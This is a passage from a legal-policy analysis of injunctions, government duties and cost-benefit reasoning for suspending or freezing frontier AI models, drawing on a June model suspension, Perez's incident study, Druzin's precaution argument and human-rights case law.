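The June suspension lasted 19 days. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that detects and blocks certain requests, to stop the demonstrated method. A short halt can therefore lead to a specific repair. However, the suspension was an export-control measure rather than an injunction. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, whereas a court would normally have to give reasons. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent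 legal process "grounded in technical facts".

The June order also affected more people than its wording suggested, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew the models from everyone. Before restricting who may use a model, a judge should ask whether the company can tell permitted users from prohibited ones.

Another reason to issue an order before release is that a court may not be able to stop the system later. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. When an agent could have been stopped but wasn't, what was missing was usually the technical means rather than the legal authority. The figures are rough because two language models classified the incidents, but they support Perez's proposal that developers should have to maintain a working way to halt their agents. A judge could make that a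 condition of release.

The claimant should probably not ask the judge to make the company publish its test results. SpaceX's AI business is challenging, on First Amendment grounds, a California law that requires developers to disclose summaries of their training data. Legal experts fear that a broad ruling for SpaceX could threaten other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. An order to show the results only to the court and the laboratory would be easier to defend and would keep dangerous details from the public.

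### Ordering a government to regulate AI

Claimants could instead sue a government, as most successful climate claimants have. Druzin and colleagues offer the fullest argument for a duty that such a lawsuit could enforce:

1. Precaution has spread beyond environmental law into treaties on public health, chemicals and biotechnology, so it can apply to AI as well.
2. Precaution requires action as well as permitting it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that governments must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" from seabed mining, even if the evidence is insufficient.
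3. The right to life points the same way. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says governments must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and can violate the right even if nobody dies.
4. A government must therefore assess the danger from AI and create a legal framework that deters threats to life, with rules on matters such as licensing, security and supervision.

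The argument supports an order requiring a state to regulate better than it supports an injunction against a company, because the duty binds only states. The reasoning about precaution is less well established. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and some scholars would limit it to environmental matters.

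Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe, because they hold most of the information about the danger. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a 2010 dispute over a pulp mill.

They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered rising seas that might make the claimants' islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The majority found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI, and claimants in an AI case would need evidence that it would soon be too late to act.

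In the United States, the weakest premise is duty. The country ratified the treaty that the committee monitors, but declared that American courts cannot enforce the treaty's rights without further legislation. The Constitution does not help much either, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that it does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence. Scientific evidence cannot create a duty, so Congress would have to pass a law ordering an agency to regulate frontier AI by a certain date. If the agency missed that deadline, someone with standing could sue.

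European claimants can rely on *Öneryıldız* and *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which require governments to regulate serious dangers. The weakest premise in their case is that an order against their own government would reduce the danger. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for environmental damage abroad that originates in its territory, and Druzin and colleagues extend this principle to AI. If they are right, the duty falls most heavily on the countries where leading developers work, above all the United States and China. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The countries that could do most to reduce the danger are therefore among those whose courts are least likely to order them to do so.

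A European order could still affect American companies that want to sell in Europe. The claimants would need evidence that developers change their models worldwide to meet European rules, instead of withholding a product from Europe or making a separate version. They would also have to explain why the EU's AI Act is inadequate. A report in which the government's own experts reached that conclusion would be very useful, as the 1991 report on the rubbish tip was in *Öneryıldız*.

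### What a halt would cost

The same abilities that make a model dangerous can make it useful. Perez notes that the two models suspended in June were valuable to drug developers and to cyber-defenders, who use such models to find software flaws before criminals do. Halting a model can therefore delay defences against the harm the court wants to prevent, especially if attackers already have a model nearly as good.

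Even a short halt can cause more deaths than it prevents. If a model would help researchers develop treatments that save 10,000 people a year, and a 60-day suspension delays the entire benefit by 60 days, about 1,640 more people die. A judge should therefore refuse an order that reduces the chance of a million deaths by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 1,000 expected deaths, but grant one that reduces it by 0.2 percentage points, which prevents 2,000. A judge could reduce the harm from a suspension by exempting vetted users. Anthropic had already limited one of the two models to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

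An injunction would also help developers outside the court's jurisdiction. According to the Associated Press, President Trump favours rapid AI development to keep the United States ahead of competitors such as China. If a foreign company is eight months behind, a 60-day suspension would cut the American lead to about six months, but a three-year freeze could leave the foreign company more than two years ahead. If that company were less careful, the freeze might increase the danger. Druzin and colleagues compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor gains by speeding up even though all would be safer if they slowed down together. They see shared legal rules as the solution, but a national court can impose them only on companies within its jurisdiction.

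Some developers seem willing to slow down if their rivals do too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints for new capabilities. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The AI users behind the antitrust lawsuit accuse the companies of publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A claimant could cite the endorsements as evidence that a slower pace would not ruin the industry. They are weaker evidence of how much it would harm patients and other users, who had no part in the proposal.

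Critics of early regulation think these drawbacks are decisive. Druzin and colleagues quote the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts do not agree that it threatens human existence, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. But Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective means, so his argument supports a narrow order better than a freeze.

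Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary damages are not enough, because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay for some of that expected harm before a catastrophe happens. These might encourage caution, but they would not stop a company about to release a dangerous model.

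A short order costs less than a long one, so it can be justified by preventing less harm. Suppose suspending one model for 60 days costs society $600 million and a three-year freeze on five companies costs $600 billion. The freeze would have to prevent 1,000 times as much expected harm to be equally worthwhile. If the suspension is just worth granting when it reduces the chance of a particular disaster by 0.05 percentage points, the freeze would have to reduce that chance by 50 points. Judges can make this comparison without putting a price on human extinction, because the value of avoiding the disaster is the same in both cases. A freeze covers far more models and may well prevent more harm, but its supporters would have to show that it prevents 1,000 times as much.

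A short order can turn into a ban if the judge keeps renewing it or sets a test that no model can pass. The judge could prevent this by letting the order expire after 60 days unless the claimant shows that the danger remains, and by lifting it sooner if the model passes the test.
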